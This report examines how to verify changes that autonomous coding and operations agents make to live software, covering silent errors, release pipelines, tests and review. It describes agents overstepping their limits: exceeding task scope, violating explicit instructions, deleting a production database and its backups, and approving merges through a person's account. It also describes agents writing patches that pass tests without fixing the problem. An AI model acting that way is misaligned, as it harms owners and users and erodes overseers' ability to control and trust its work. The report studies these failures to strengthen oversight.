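# Verifying changes that autonomous agents make to live software systems

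## How agents change software that is already in use

Verifying an agent's change to live software means establishing that the change did what the owner wanted. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or changing settings. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) uses much the same definition for its interviews with software developers, excluding AI that only auto-completes code. A live system is software that real users or other systems are using while someone changes it, such as a web shop that is in use around the clock.

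An agent usually starts from an instruction in ordinary language, such as "apply the new tax rule to children's shoes". It searches the program's files for the relevant code, writes an edit, runs the program or its tests, reads the output and edits again. When the output looks right, it stops and writes a work report, its own account of what it changed, checked and achieved. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, called RACER. Meta's developers give it well-defined tasks, such as deleting unused code or moving a program to a newer framework. RACER writes the change in a sealed-off environment, runs verification steps, submits the result, and tries again if the program fails to build or a test fails. At the time of the study, about 3,000 of its changes were entering Meta's code each week, 59% of them without any human revision.

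The best current number from outside the largest companies comes from Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications. In June 2026 it announced that coding agents trigger more than half of all deployments on its platform, up from under 3% six months earlier. A deployment puts a version of a program onto servers where it can run. The share includes previews, which are trial copies for a team to look at. According to Vercel's *Environments* documentation page, the platform by default builds a preview whenever someone pushes work to a side branch of the code, and only a change to the main branch goes to the public site. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, points out that agents generate a lot of previews and reads the figure as evidence about who starts a change. The figure gives little idea of how much agent-written code the public is using.

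### Code, settings and stored data

Agents change live systems in three ways, and most software engineering checks were developed for only one of them.

Editing a program's code doesn't affect users until a person or an automatic process builds a new version and puts it on the servers. Before that happens, the company can test the edit and reject it. The old version stays in the archive, so the company can normally go back to it.

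Settings are values that a running service reads, such as how much memory it may use, which users see a new feature, and who may read a database. A single command can change them, and the service's behavior changes immediately. Microsoft sells the Azure SRE Agent, which looks after services on its Azure cloud. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, which means keeping services running.) According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the agent can run any command that a person could type into Azure's command-line tool, including commands to restart a web application, resize a virtual machine, or grant someone an access role. None of these requires a new version of the program, so a company that relies on its code tests to catch mistakes has no way to catch a bad command.

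Stored data are records such as prices, balances, addresses and past orders. An agent may correct a batch of them with a script, or carry out a migration, which reorganises the database so that a new version of the program can use it. These changes overwrite the existing data, so restoring an earlier version of the code does not recover the old data. paddo gives the example of engineers who switch off a new feature and then find that the old one reads a column the migration deleted. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention that agents have also erased whole production databases.

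One task can involve changes to code, configuration and stored data. For example, a new tax rule might need a line of code, a rate in a settings file and a tax category on several thousand stored products.

Four large outages that paddo collects show how much damage changes can do when they bypass the checks on code. They occurred at Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's cloud and the code-hosting site GitHub between October 2025 and February 2026. At Cloudflare, a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which made a file too large for the company's software. The software crashed, and the outage lasted nearly six hours. None of the four accounts involves an AI agent. In each, a change in configuration or data, or automation acting on them, triggered a flaw in the code that had been harmless until then, and the trigger never passed through the checks on code. According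 to paddo, companies' fastest ways of changing a system usually bypass those checks, with more people involved and less review.

Some settings govern the release process, such as which tests a change must pass, who has to approve it, and what triggers a return to the old version. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, treat control over these settings as a separate level of authority. An agent that loosens an approval rule has a wider effect than one that repairs a faulty program, because the rule applies to every later change. In May 2026 they found no publicly documented system that let an agent alter such rules without a person's consent. Their survey covered selected examples and relied partly on vendors' documents, so it is weaker evidence about what companies do in private.

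### The path of a change

At a careful company, a code change goes through six steps: editing, testing, review, release to a few servers, release to all servers, and monitoring. An agent can act without a person at any step if the company has set it up to do so.

The edit is made in a separate copy of the code, where a mistake harms nobody, and then tested. A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For example, a test of a tax function might enter an order for 100 euros and check that the tax is 20 euros. Agents, including RACER, commonly do both steps alone. Some of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

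In review, someone other than the author reads the proposed edit (a "pull request" on GitHub) and approves or rejects it. Approval allows a merge, which adds the edit to the main copy of the code. For a long time, this step required a person. Barnes and colleagues found in May 2026 that humans still approved changes before merging across the major platforms. At Meta, however, some of RACER's changes can already enter the code without human review if they pass automatic safety checks, which include a risk score and a second AI system that reads the edit.

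*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the records of Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is technical lead. Between 3 and 16 October 2026 the team made 263 merges, excluding those by a routine update bot, and each had an approval from an account other than the author's, as the rules required. For 71 of them, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In some of these cases the agent passed on a decision Manji had made, and in others the agent made the decision, but nobody recorded which were which. GitHub listed all 71 as ordinary approvals by the technical lead, so a record of approval is no longer proof that a person looked at the change. Agents also issued most of the merge commands from Manji's account.

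Pre-deployment testing consists of the tests and reviews a change must pass before it reaches users. The change then goes to a canary group, the small share of servers or users that receives it first. Comparable servers or users still on the old version serve as the control group. During the release, health checks evaluate measurements such as the share of requests that fail, and return pass or fail. The release can continue to everyone if the checks pass, while a failure can trigger a rollback, which returns the system to the version or state it had before the change. None of this needs a person once engineers have written the rules. Large companies, including Meta, release much of their software in stages.

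Many live systems don't use a canary group. With Vercel's default settings, a successful deployment from the main branch goes to all visitors immediately. Vercel's *Agentic Infrastructure* presents it as an advantage that agents can write code, open a pull request, inspect the preview and ship to production without human intervention.

Monitoring continues for as long as the software runs. Engineers collect logs and measurements and attach alarms to them. They may also add runtime checks, which are pieces of code that inspect a running program's inputs, records or outputs and flag violated conditions. An outcome check is a runtime check on whether the task succeeded, however the program did it. For example, a shop's outcome check could compare the tax on a finished order with the legal rate.

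Agents increasingly respond to alarms as well, which often means changing settings on a service in use. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two modes for the Azure SRE Agent. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review mode for incidents in production, but new incident plans and scheduled tasks use Autonomous mode by default. Even in Review mode, only operations on the cloud infrastructure need approval, so the agent can take other actions, such as sending an e-mail, without it.

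Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to fix many incidents but worries about the exceptional case in which an agent with permission to act tries a repair, makes the incident worse, and brings in a person only after several failed attempts. That person then has to work out both the original fault and everything the agent did in response.

### Errors that raise no alarm

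Suppose a shop receives 200,000 orders a day. An agent edits the code that calculates tax, and the shop starts charging the wrong amount on 1 order in 200, with no error message. Normally, 1% of the shop's orders lead to a refund request. Of the customers charged the wrong amount, 1 in 10 complains.

If an agent's edit breaks a shop's checkout page, customers see an error, payments stop, and alarms on both alert the shop within minutes. But if the edit only makes the tax calculation wrong, pages still load at their usual speed and payments succeed, so every measurement of whether the software is running comes back normal.

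Engineers faced a version of this problem well before agents. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and concluded that most involved faults subtler than a crash. They describe a service as having an observer, which gathers signs of health, and a reactor, which starts repairs when the observer reports trouble. They call the programs or people that use the service "apps". A gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the service unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy.

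Their simplest illustration is a server whose request-handling part has frozen. Another part of the same server still sends out its regular "heartbeat" signal, and the failure detector listens only for heartbeats. A customer gets no answer, the detector reports health, and no repair begins. Something close to this happened on Azure with virtual machines that had lost much of their network connection. The detector received their heartbeats by a local route that did not touch the broken connection, so recovery waited until a user reported the problem. The possible combinations are these:

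| | Detector reports health | Detector reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Users notice no problem | Normal operation, or a fault still too small to notice | Early warning, or a false alarm |
| Users notice a problem | Gray failure | Crash, or another failure visible to both |

A crash is bad for users but easy on the engineers, since the detector and the users agree and repair can start.

A silent error is one that makes results wrong while every automatic indicator stays normal, so that no usable alarm reaches a person. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one AI assistant in daily operation, defines silent failure by an error signal that "never reaches a human in actionable form", which includes a warning in a log that nobody reads. The study builds on the idea of gray failure, in which some user has noticed that something is wrong. The shop's error fits this idea only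 loosely, because most of the overcharged or undercharged customers say nothing, and many may never look at the tax line on a receipt. Gray failures also tend to grow until the system goes down, as when a program slowly uses up its memory, and the detector then reports them. A wrong tax calculation puts no strain on the server, so it can continue for as long as the shop operates.

A miss is a real failure that a check does not detect. The shop's alarm on failed payments misses the tax error because the error does not affect what the alarm measures, so adjusting its threshold would not help. A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing is wrong. For example, refund requests might jump after a holiday sale and cause a check on refunds to halt a good release. When a check measures something relevant, making it more sensitive usually reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and engineers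 who get too many false alarms stop paying attention to them.

The silence span is the time from the start of a silent error until somebody notices it. For the shop, the span starts with the first wrongly taxed order, which may come days after the agent's edit, and ends when a person realises that something is wrong, even if the repair takes another week. In the system Wu studied, silence spans ranged from 13 hours to 60 days.

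## How an agent's edit causes an error that nobody notices

The assistant that Wu studied has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It answers messages on WhatsApp and Discord through OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. It also runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting new research papers and sending an evening digest. Two AI systems can make changes to this setup. The first is the assistant itself, which runs mainly on a version of Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, and can write files while it works. The second is Claude, Anthropic's model, which Wu uses as a coding agent to help write and repair the software around the assistant.

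The study covers 22 incidents from 9 April to 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, went unnoticed for a time, and ended with a full written investigation. The investigation had to trace the causes, from the first event to what the user saw, before anyone attempted a fix. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests, which each test one small part of a program, and 827 automatic governance checks, which compare the system with written rules, such as the rule that every job listed as active must appear in the computer's schedule.

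The collection excludes errors that a test caught or a crash revealed, so it can show how silent errors work but not what share of all errors are silent. It covers only one system with one operator. Wu and Claude, who built the system, classified the incidents without an independent rater, and Claude drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu has published the investigations and the code, so others can check the counts and dates, but the classification rests on the pair's judgment. Wu concedes that other observers might disagree about whether two or three of the incidents were silent.

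### Five ways for an error to stay silent

Wu classifies the incidents by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated programs.

| Class | What happens | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A. Environment quirk | Correct code runs on a system that behaves differently from the developer's | 1, plus 6 smaller events |
| B. Wrong assumption | Code relies on file locations or input formats that the live system doesn't have | 4 |
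| C. Lost error | A program discards an error or passes it on without its cause | 5 |
| D. Fabrication | Faulty input turns into believable false output, usually through a language model | 4 |
| E. Missed step or blind instrument | An operating step never happens, or a diagnostic tool fails and its output looks normal | 8 |

A class A error stopped the watchdog, a script that checks on other jobs. Wu and Claude developed the software on Linux, but the live system runs on macOS, whose version of a common text-processing tool aborts when it reads an invalid character. The watchdog was set to stop at the first error, so it stopped when the tool aborted. No other program checked whether the watchdog was running, and it stayed down for seven days. During that time, the lack of alarms was not evidence that the other jobs were working.

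In class B, a function checked three locations for the file that lists all scheduled jobs, but the deployment process had put the file in a fourth. The function continued without the list and noted this in a log that nobody read. The error lasted five days, and a related feature that should have recorded health scores never ran. The tests passed because they used sample files laid out according to the same wrong assumption about the file's location.

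The class C case is a batch edit in which an automated tool inserted the same code into eight job scripts as part of a new validation step. The code needed to read an environment variable, a setting that the computer makes available to programs, but the tool forgot to import the Python module that does this. The new code therefore failed in all eight scripts as soon as it ran. A guard around it caught the error and let each job continue without the validation, a design called fail-open. The jobs finished normally and the tests passed. The syntax check also passed because it examined the files as shell scripts and could not check the Python inside them.

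Failing open is often sensible. For example, a shop would usually rather accept an order than lose it because an optional check broke. But a broken check then looks the same as one that found nothing wrong.

The best-known class in Wu's study is probably D, in which the user receives something false that reads well. Every night, one job sends about 290 notes to a language model in batches and then asks the model to find connections among the results. One night, a malformed character in text copied from the web made the program fail halfway through writing a request. It sent the incomplete request, and the server returned error 400, meaning that it could not read the request. The function that handled the batch printed this error on the same output channel that it used to return results, so the job stored the error messages as findings. In the last step, the job asked the model to look for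 patterns across these messages. The model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models), and the user received it as a routine digest. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible". The most important of several repairs changed a single line so that diagnostic messages went to a separate channel.

Class E includes the muted assistant. OpenClaw can wake the assistant at intervals to check whether anything needs attention, which it calls a heartbeat (unrelated to the server heartbeats in Azure). In Wu's system, a file named HEARTBEAT.md controlled this feature. Any text in the file switched on an instruction telling the model to answer with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. After dealing with an alert, the assistant noted in this file that the task was complete. From then on, the model answered the user's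 ordinary messages with the code word. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation page, the software drops any message that consists only of this word. Every component worked as designed, but the user got no replies for 13 hours.

### Which errors came from an agent's edit

The muted assistant is the clearest example of an agent's own edit causing a silent error. The assistant wrote one harmless-looking sentence to a file that was a setting, so the change took effect immediately, before any test ran. Wu's remedy was to block the assistant from writing to files that have a special meaning for the software.

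The batch edit is less clearly the work of an agent. Wu attributes it to "an automated batch tool" and doesn't say whether Claude wrote or ran the tool. A coding agent could easily make this mistake, since it can repeat a plausible edit in many files within seconds, but so could a script that a person wrote.

An agent can also cause a silent error by leaving something out. On the blogging site DEV Community, Wu (2026) describes a new analysis job that was listed as active but had never run, because nobody had added it to the Mac's schedule. At the time, this step happened only if Claude ran a command after each change to the code. The job missed two nightly runs before the user noticed, after 48 hours. A job that never starts writes no log, so there was no error message to find. Two programs that should have caught the omission had bugs, and one could report success when the computer had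 rejected the new schedule entry.

The false platform crisis came from the system around the model. The model wrote the article, but it didn't change any code, settings or stored data, and it would probably have written something sensible if the program had given it the right input. The dead watchdog and the misplaced job list also came from the surrounding system, as did an earlier failure that Wu describes in the same blog. In that failure, the schedule entries for three jobs lacked a short prefix that loads the environment variables, so the jobs sent their WhatsApp notifications to a placeholder phone number for three days. All 692 tests that existed then still passed, because they checked the programs and the fault was in the schedule.

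*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioners' records, similarly concludes that many failures that look like a model's mistake begin elsewhere in the system. In Wu's case, the two are harder to separate because Claude also helped to build the surrounding system, and Wu rarely says whether a person or Claude wrote a faulty line. Some of the system's errors may therefore have begun as an agent's edit weeks earlier. Claude also helped to write the investigations, including any into code that it had written.

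### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Each investigation in Wu's study divides the cause into three parts: the trigger, which sets off the failure; the amplifier, which is the design flaw that lets it spread; and the concealer, which keeps people from noticing. With the eight scripts, the trigger was the missing import, the amplifier was the tool that copied the mistake into eight files, and the concealer was the fail-open guard. In the false analysis, the trigger was a malformed character, and the amplifier was the shared output channel, which turned the failure into input for the model. The concealer was the finished article, which looked like any other digest.

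The shop's tax error might work the same way. Suppose the agent's new code charges the reduced rate on products marked as children's shoes and the standard rate on everything else. A supplier sends a product list in which some children's shoes have no category, so customers who buy them pay too much tax. The missing categories are the trigger. The amplifier is the agent's decision to have the code apply the standard rate when the category is blank, instead of stopping with an error. The concealer is the lack of an outcome check on the tax.

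The quickest repair is to fill in the missing categories, but this keeps the charges correct only until the supplier sends another incomplete list. Wu argues that triggers are unlimited, because there will always be another malformed character or incomplete file, while a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers, which its owner can change. The shop's code could raise an error instead of calculating tax when a product has no category. This would block some orders, but it would make the error visible.

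According to Wu, every failure that recurred during the study had followed a repair that fixed only the immediate trigger. Two days before the batch edit, for instance, one script was missing an import, and the repair covered only that script. Wu also thinks a coding agent makes such repairs more tempting, because it can produce a plausible fix for a symptom very quickly. In one case, five successive fixes failed to solve a problem that required copying a single file.

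Wu found a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer in nearly every incident. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the investigation template required the writers to name all three, so they were likely to find them. The scheme is useful as a list of questions to ask after a failure, but nobody has shown that most silent errors naturally have this structure.

### Where errors lasted longest

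The muted assistant had the shortest silence span that Wu reports, at 13 hours. The paper also describes a shorter, nine-hour outage of the whole messaging gateway, during which three separate alarms failed.

The longest case, at 60 days, was a failing backup to an external drive. macOS blocked the backup because it denies scheduled jobs full disk access by default. Over several weeks, Wu and Claude tested and rejected six explanations, including the drive's format, file ownership and a physical disconnection. macOS was also silently blocking their diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the diagnosis program recorded as normal. They found the cause in the operating system's log. Since people were investigating the failure for much of the 60 days, the figure seems to measure the time until they understood the cause. The failure must have gone unnoticed for less time than that.

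A fault discovered later in the same system is a clearer example and lasted longer. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes two jobs that were supposed to save material in the assistant's knowledge base but called the saving program with options it did not recognise. The program discarded the material, saved a note containing only the name of the first option, printed "recorded" and reported success. Over about five months, it produced 327 such notes, which went into the search index, the weekly review and the nightly analysis. Wu found the fault on 28 September 2026 during an unrelated check, when a count that should have been positive was zero.

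The error began five months earlier, near the end of April, within the period of the first study. That study missed it because it could only include failures that somebody had already found. Its longest silence span is therefore a lower limit, and the system may contain older errors that nobody has found.

Wu attributes the long spans to how far a fault lies from any check, and says they have little to do with how complicated the code is. Faults inside a single program tended to surface quickly, because a test or the next run exposed them. The long-lived ones sat between parts that each worked as intended, such as a job and the operating system's permissions, or the stored code and the version installed on the Mac. Wu later labeled 24 incidents from the system, and in 16 of them the text delivered to the user contained nothing that a reader could have recognised as wrong. The explanation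 is plausible, but it is based on reading a small number of incidents, not on a statistical comparison. For the shop, it suggests that the riskiest place is where the tax code meets the supplier's product list, since tests of the tax code would use product lists written by the shop's own developers.

### Changes that nobody asked for

An agent makes an error of scope when it changes something it was not asked to touch. Suppose the agent adding the tax rule also tidies up a rounding function, which the shop uses for refunds too. The tests for the tax rule pass, but some refunds are now a cent too low. People tend to look for mistakes in the part of the system they wanted changed. For a code change, the reviewer at least receives a list of every edited line, but there may be no such list if the agent changes a setting or deletes a record with a command.

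In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when an instruction leaves the scope unclear. They built 69 tasks from routine operations work, such as deleting an old branch of the code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behavior of a tool. They produced 32 versions of each instruction, or 2,208 in total. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the object (four levels), and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one in production (two levels). The files, tools and correct action stay the same across all versions of a task, so the wording should account for any systematic difference in what the agents do.

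The agents worked in isolated containers and didn't need approval to run commands. After each run, a program compared the files and services with their state before the run, using one list of objects the agent should change and another of objects it had to leave untouched. An agent could fail by acting on the wrong object or by doing more than the task required, including using a more destructive command than necessary.

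Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of an agent program and a model. Depending on the combination, the agents crossed at least one boundary in 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs. Excluding the many runs in which the agent took no action that counted, the share was 55.8 to 67.8%. The paper's abstract incorrectly presents this higher range as a share of all runs.

How clearly the instruction identified the object made the largest difference. When the instruction named one unique object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were entirely correct. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one" where several candidates existed, the figure was 8.6%. The agents usually picked a likely candidate and acted. The possible damage hardly affected whether they acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when the instruction pointed to a contained system and in 64.0% when it pointed to a shared one.

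How often agents asked for clarification depended on both the model and the program it ran in. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38 to 45% of all runs, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex program but in 10.5% inside OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

Results were worst for tasks that change a running system. Agents exceeded the scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with at most 37.6% in each of the other seven areas. Ji and colleagues treat the 77.2% as only a trend because it comes from few tasks. One of these tasks is to silence a single known alert on a development system. If an agent silences other alerts too, later errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

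These percentages don't predict how often agents overstep in companies. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague, many of the services were simulated, and the agents had nobody to ask. The three models are also much weaker than the strongest ones available in late 2026. In addition, the test counts every crossed boundary, and some crossings are obvious. Ji and colleagues cite the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups, and car-rental businesses that relied on the system noticed at once.

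In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. Using a language model, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. In 10.20% of these episodes, the agent had gone beyond the request, for instance by treating a question about the code as permission to change it. In 38.33%, it had violated an explicit instruction, which can also be an error of scope. One developer wanted a minimal change to allow empty values in a single database column, but the agent expanded it into a full migration.

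Most of the 16,118 episodes only wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust. About 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent had exceeded an explicit limit on its authority, such as by finalising a release without confirmation. The severity ratings are rough, since the language model agreed with human experts on only 64% of a sample. A larger problem is that Tang and colleagues could only count episodes in which the developer objected, so the damage figures leave out any unrequested change that the developer never noticed.

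## Why testing and review before release miss some errors

Testing before deployment is the easiest way to stop an agent's error. A test usually takes seconds, and a company can repeat it on every later edit with almost no effort. A failed test reveals the error before any customer sees it, while the agent is still working on the task and can correct its code. Tests also keep known errors from returning. Once the shop has found its tax error, a developer can add a test with a pair of children's shoes that has no category, and any later edit that brings the error back will fail that test.

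That test is easy to write once the error has come to light. Before that, somebody has to think of it.

### What a passing test leaves open

A test covers only the inputs that its author chose. The shop charges the wrong tax on 1 order in 200. If its tests used 20 real orders picked at random, the chance that at least one would show the error is about 10%, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 600 orders. Somebody would also have to work out the correct tax for each order. In practice, developers and agents mostly make up tidy examples in which every product has a category, and even 600 of those would miss the error.

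*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a paper on AI code reviewers, describes an agent's fix for Django, a framework for building websites. An automatically generated test failed on the old code and passed on the agent's version, as it should for a good fix. But the test covered only part of the required behavior, and the fix still failed the project's official tests. Failing a generated test is therefore stronger evidence that a fix is wrong than passing one is that it is correct.

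Many teams measure how much of the code their tests run, which is called coverage. Code with high coverage can still contain errors that the tests miss, because a test can run a line without checking what the line produces. For example, a test that places an order and checks only that the payment succeeds will run the shop's tax code but pass even if the tax is wrong. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark on which agents repair security flaws, includes a check that compares the program's output on harmless inputs with the correct output. Without this check, the agents' success rates would have been 4.7 to 11.3 percentage points higher, depending on the agent, because the benchmark would have counted repairs that passed every other check but changed how the program behaved in normal use.

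The expected result in a test can also be wrong, and this is more likely when the same agent writes both the code and the test. The shop's agent wrote code that charges the standard rate when a category is blank, and it could write a test that expects that rate. It would pass, but if a developer later corrected the code, the test would fail and make the correction look like the mistake. The personal assistant in the previous section had a similar problem because its sample files repeated the developers' wrong assumption about where a file was.

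Tests can miss an error when the same model wrote both the code and the tests, because both may contain the same misreading of the task. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, distinguish this problem from one in which an agent sees the tests and adjusts its code until they pass. A company can deal with the second problem by hiding some tests until the agent has finished, but this does not help with the first. Human programmers also misread tasks and write tests that repeat the mistake, but a company can ask a second person to write the tests, which provides more independence than using a second copy of the same model.

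Even a good test runs in a simplified copy of the live system. The shop's tax code might request the current rate from another service and use the standard rate if no response arrives within a second. The service always responds at once in the test environment, but it slows down during a holiday sale, and some customers pay the standard rate on children's shoes. The test database is also usually smaller and tidier than the real one. Permissions can differ too, as with the backup that macOS blocked. The shop's test account might be able to read a new table of tax rates that the live program cannot.

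Some errors occur only at certain times. If a new tax rule starts at midnight in Berlin but a shop's servers use universal time, in winter the shop will charge the old rate for the first hour of the day. A test that uses noon on a fixed date will not catch this error.

The software that runs the tests can be at fault too. Wu and colleagues recall an early experiment in automatically repairing bugs in PHP, a programming language. The setup used the repaired version of PHP to help judge whether that version passed its tests, so a bad repair could affect the results.

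Some faults appear only after hours, or only when two programs work together. Suppose the shop's servers keep a copy of the tax rates in memory and refresh it once a day. An agent adds the new rate in a format that the refresh program can't read. A test that starts a fresh server and runs for four minutes ends before the refresh, and the live system works normally until the next morning. Or suppose the agent changes the tax calculation at the checkout, but the refund service still uses its own copy of the old rule. Both services pass their own tests, but customers who return shoes get the wrong amount back.

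A company can test for each of these by copying real product data into the test environment, simulating a busy day, or leaving a new version running overnight. But the cost rises quickly, and there are too many combinations of services, data and times to test them all.

### Review when agents write most of the code

A reviewer can catch errors that no test covers, but needs time and the right information. In the shop's case, the standard rate looks like a sensible default for a blank category. To object, the reviewer would have to know how often the supplier leaves categories blank, and the edit doesn't show that.

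Reviewers are getting less time to check each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, engineers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

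The company coped mainly by using software to review changes. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, and in about half of all pull requests the human reviewers only clicked to approve. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same person in the same month, those labeled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than the others. The drop in human review seems to come from the total volume of pull requests, so human-written changes get less attention too.

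Public projects may review agents' work even less. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. The share that nobody reviewed is probably lower, since people may have looked at some of these without recording it.

AI reviewers are fast enough to keep up, but their judgment is not yet good enough to replace a person's. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports how often various models accepted wrong work and rejected correct work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong work and rejected 7.8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4% of the wrong work but rejected 58.4% of the correct work, which is only slightly better than rejecting 59% of everything at random. Ordinary changes at a company may be easier to judge than the work in this test. Still, neither model would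 be much use as the only reviewer, because Claude Opus 5.5 misses most errors and GPT-6 Astra rejects so much correct work that engineers would soon ignore it.

### Wrong fixes that pass the tests

Most measurements of how often a wrong change passes its tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. An AI tool receives a report and the project's code from that time, then writes a patch, a set of edits meant to solve the problem. The benchmark counts the problem as solved if the patched code passes tests from the project.

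Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed along with their own fix. They ran all of the developers' tests on 877 passing patches from three tools, and 68 (7.8%) failed. One of these patches changed how Django writes the data it keeps about a visitor's session. It passed the benchmark's tests but was incompatible with Django's existing function for reading that data. The shop's refund service could fail for the same reason, since the agent changed only one of two parts that have to agree.

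A company that runs its full set of tests on every change would have caught all 68, so the 7.8% mostly reflects a shortcut in the benchmark. To find out how many wrong patches pass the full set too, Wang and colleagues had a language model write new tests to distinguish each of the tool's patches from the developers' own fix. For 29.6% of the patches, they found a test that one version passed and the other failed.

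A difference is not necessarily an error, because a problem often has more than one good fix. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. Assuming the sample is typical, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In a certain mode, SymPy rejected ordinary points with a false error about imaginary coordinates. The tool's patch turned off the check in that mode, which removed the false error but also let SymPy accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates. An agent fixing a false error in the shop's tax code could easily do the same thing.

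These tools date from before March 2025 and solved only 53 to 62% of the benchmark's problems, so their results are weak evidence about today's agents. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, examined better agents, the 30 highest-ranked at a time when the best of them solved 78.8% of the problems. They first added tests for relevant code that the existing tests didn't reach. Then they generated patches that looked plausible but were wrong, and added tests to expose them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed before, and the top agent's score fell to 62.2%. Jarmak also recommends keeping tests that reject plausible wrong patches, because the strength of a set of tests depends on the wrong behavior it can reject.

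The *SWE-ABS* conference slides classify 100 of the newly rejected patches. In 46%, the logic was wrong but happened to work in the tested cases. In another 29%, the agent had fixed the main case but missed related places in the code. The shop would have the second kind of error if the agent corrected the tax at checkout but not on the invoice.

The one-in-five figure can't be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' 11%, because tougher tests find more errors whichever agent wrote the patch. Tougher tests can also reject a correct patch that solves the problem in an unexpected way. Manual inspection avoids this, but it limits the sample size. *EviACT* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 100 passing patches from a repair system using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The inspectors judged that 78 were correct and 12 fit the tests without solving the general problem. They could not decide on the other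 10. Somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches therefore seem to have been wrong, for agents that were good in early 2026 but weaker than the best ones now.

Some of the benchmark's tests have the opposite fault and require details that aren't in the problem report. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags problems whose tests look too specific. On average, 31% of the top 30 entries in the ranking solved a flagged problem, while 88% solved an unflagged one. Some of the agents' failures may therefore be correct fixes that a test rejected, although flagged problems also tend to be harder. In a company, such a test causes a false alarm and delays a good change. It may also lead an agent to distort the code to pass the test.

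The research organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches, without telling them who had written each one. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests, yet the maintainers would not have merged about half of the passing ones. Some of their reasons concerned style, but in other cases the patch did not solve the problem or broke other code.

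The maintainers' judgments were also imperfect. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The estimate of one half already allows for this inconsistency. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents couldn't respond to criticism as a human developer would. The result still suggests that careful reviewers find faults that tests miss, which makes the thinner reviews at He and colleagues' company a greater loss.

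### What happens to agent code after merging

Benchmarks can't measure what happens to code after a real project accepts it. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code written by agents and humans in 182 public GitHub projects, using changes from May 2025 to May 2026. They identified agents' work by names and signatures in each commit (a recorded set of edits), such as the line Claude's coding tool often adds to name Claude as co-author.

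Their method borrows from medical studies that follow patients over time. Every line of code that a commit adds enters the study on the day it is merged. A program follows the line through all later commits, even when other edits move it within the file. The line survives if it is still there unchanged at the end of the study. Otherwise, the program records which commit changed or deleted it and when. Xia and Miller also sorted these later commits by purpose, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or tidying up. They used fixed rules for this and a language model for unclear cases, and the labels agreed closely with a human's in a sample of 100.

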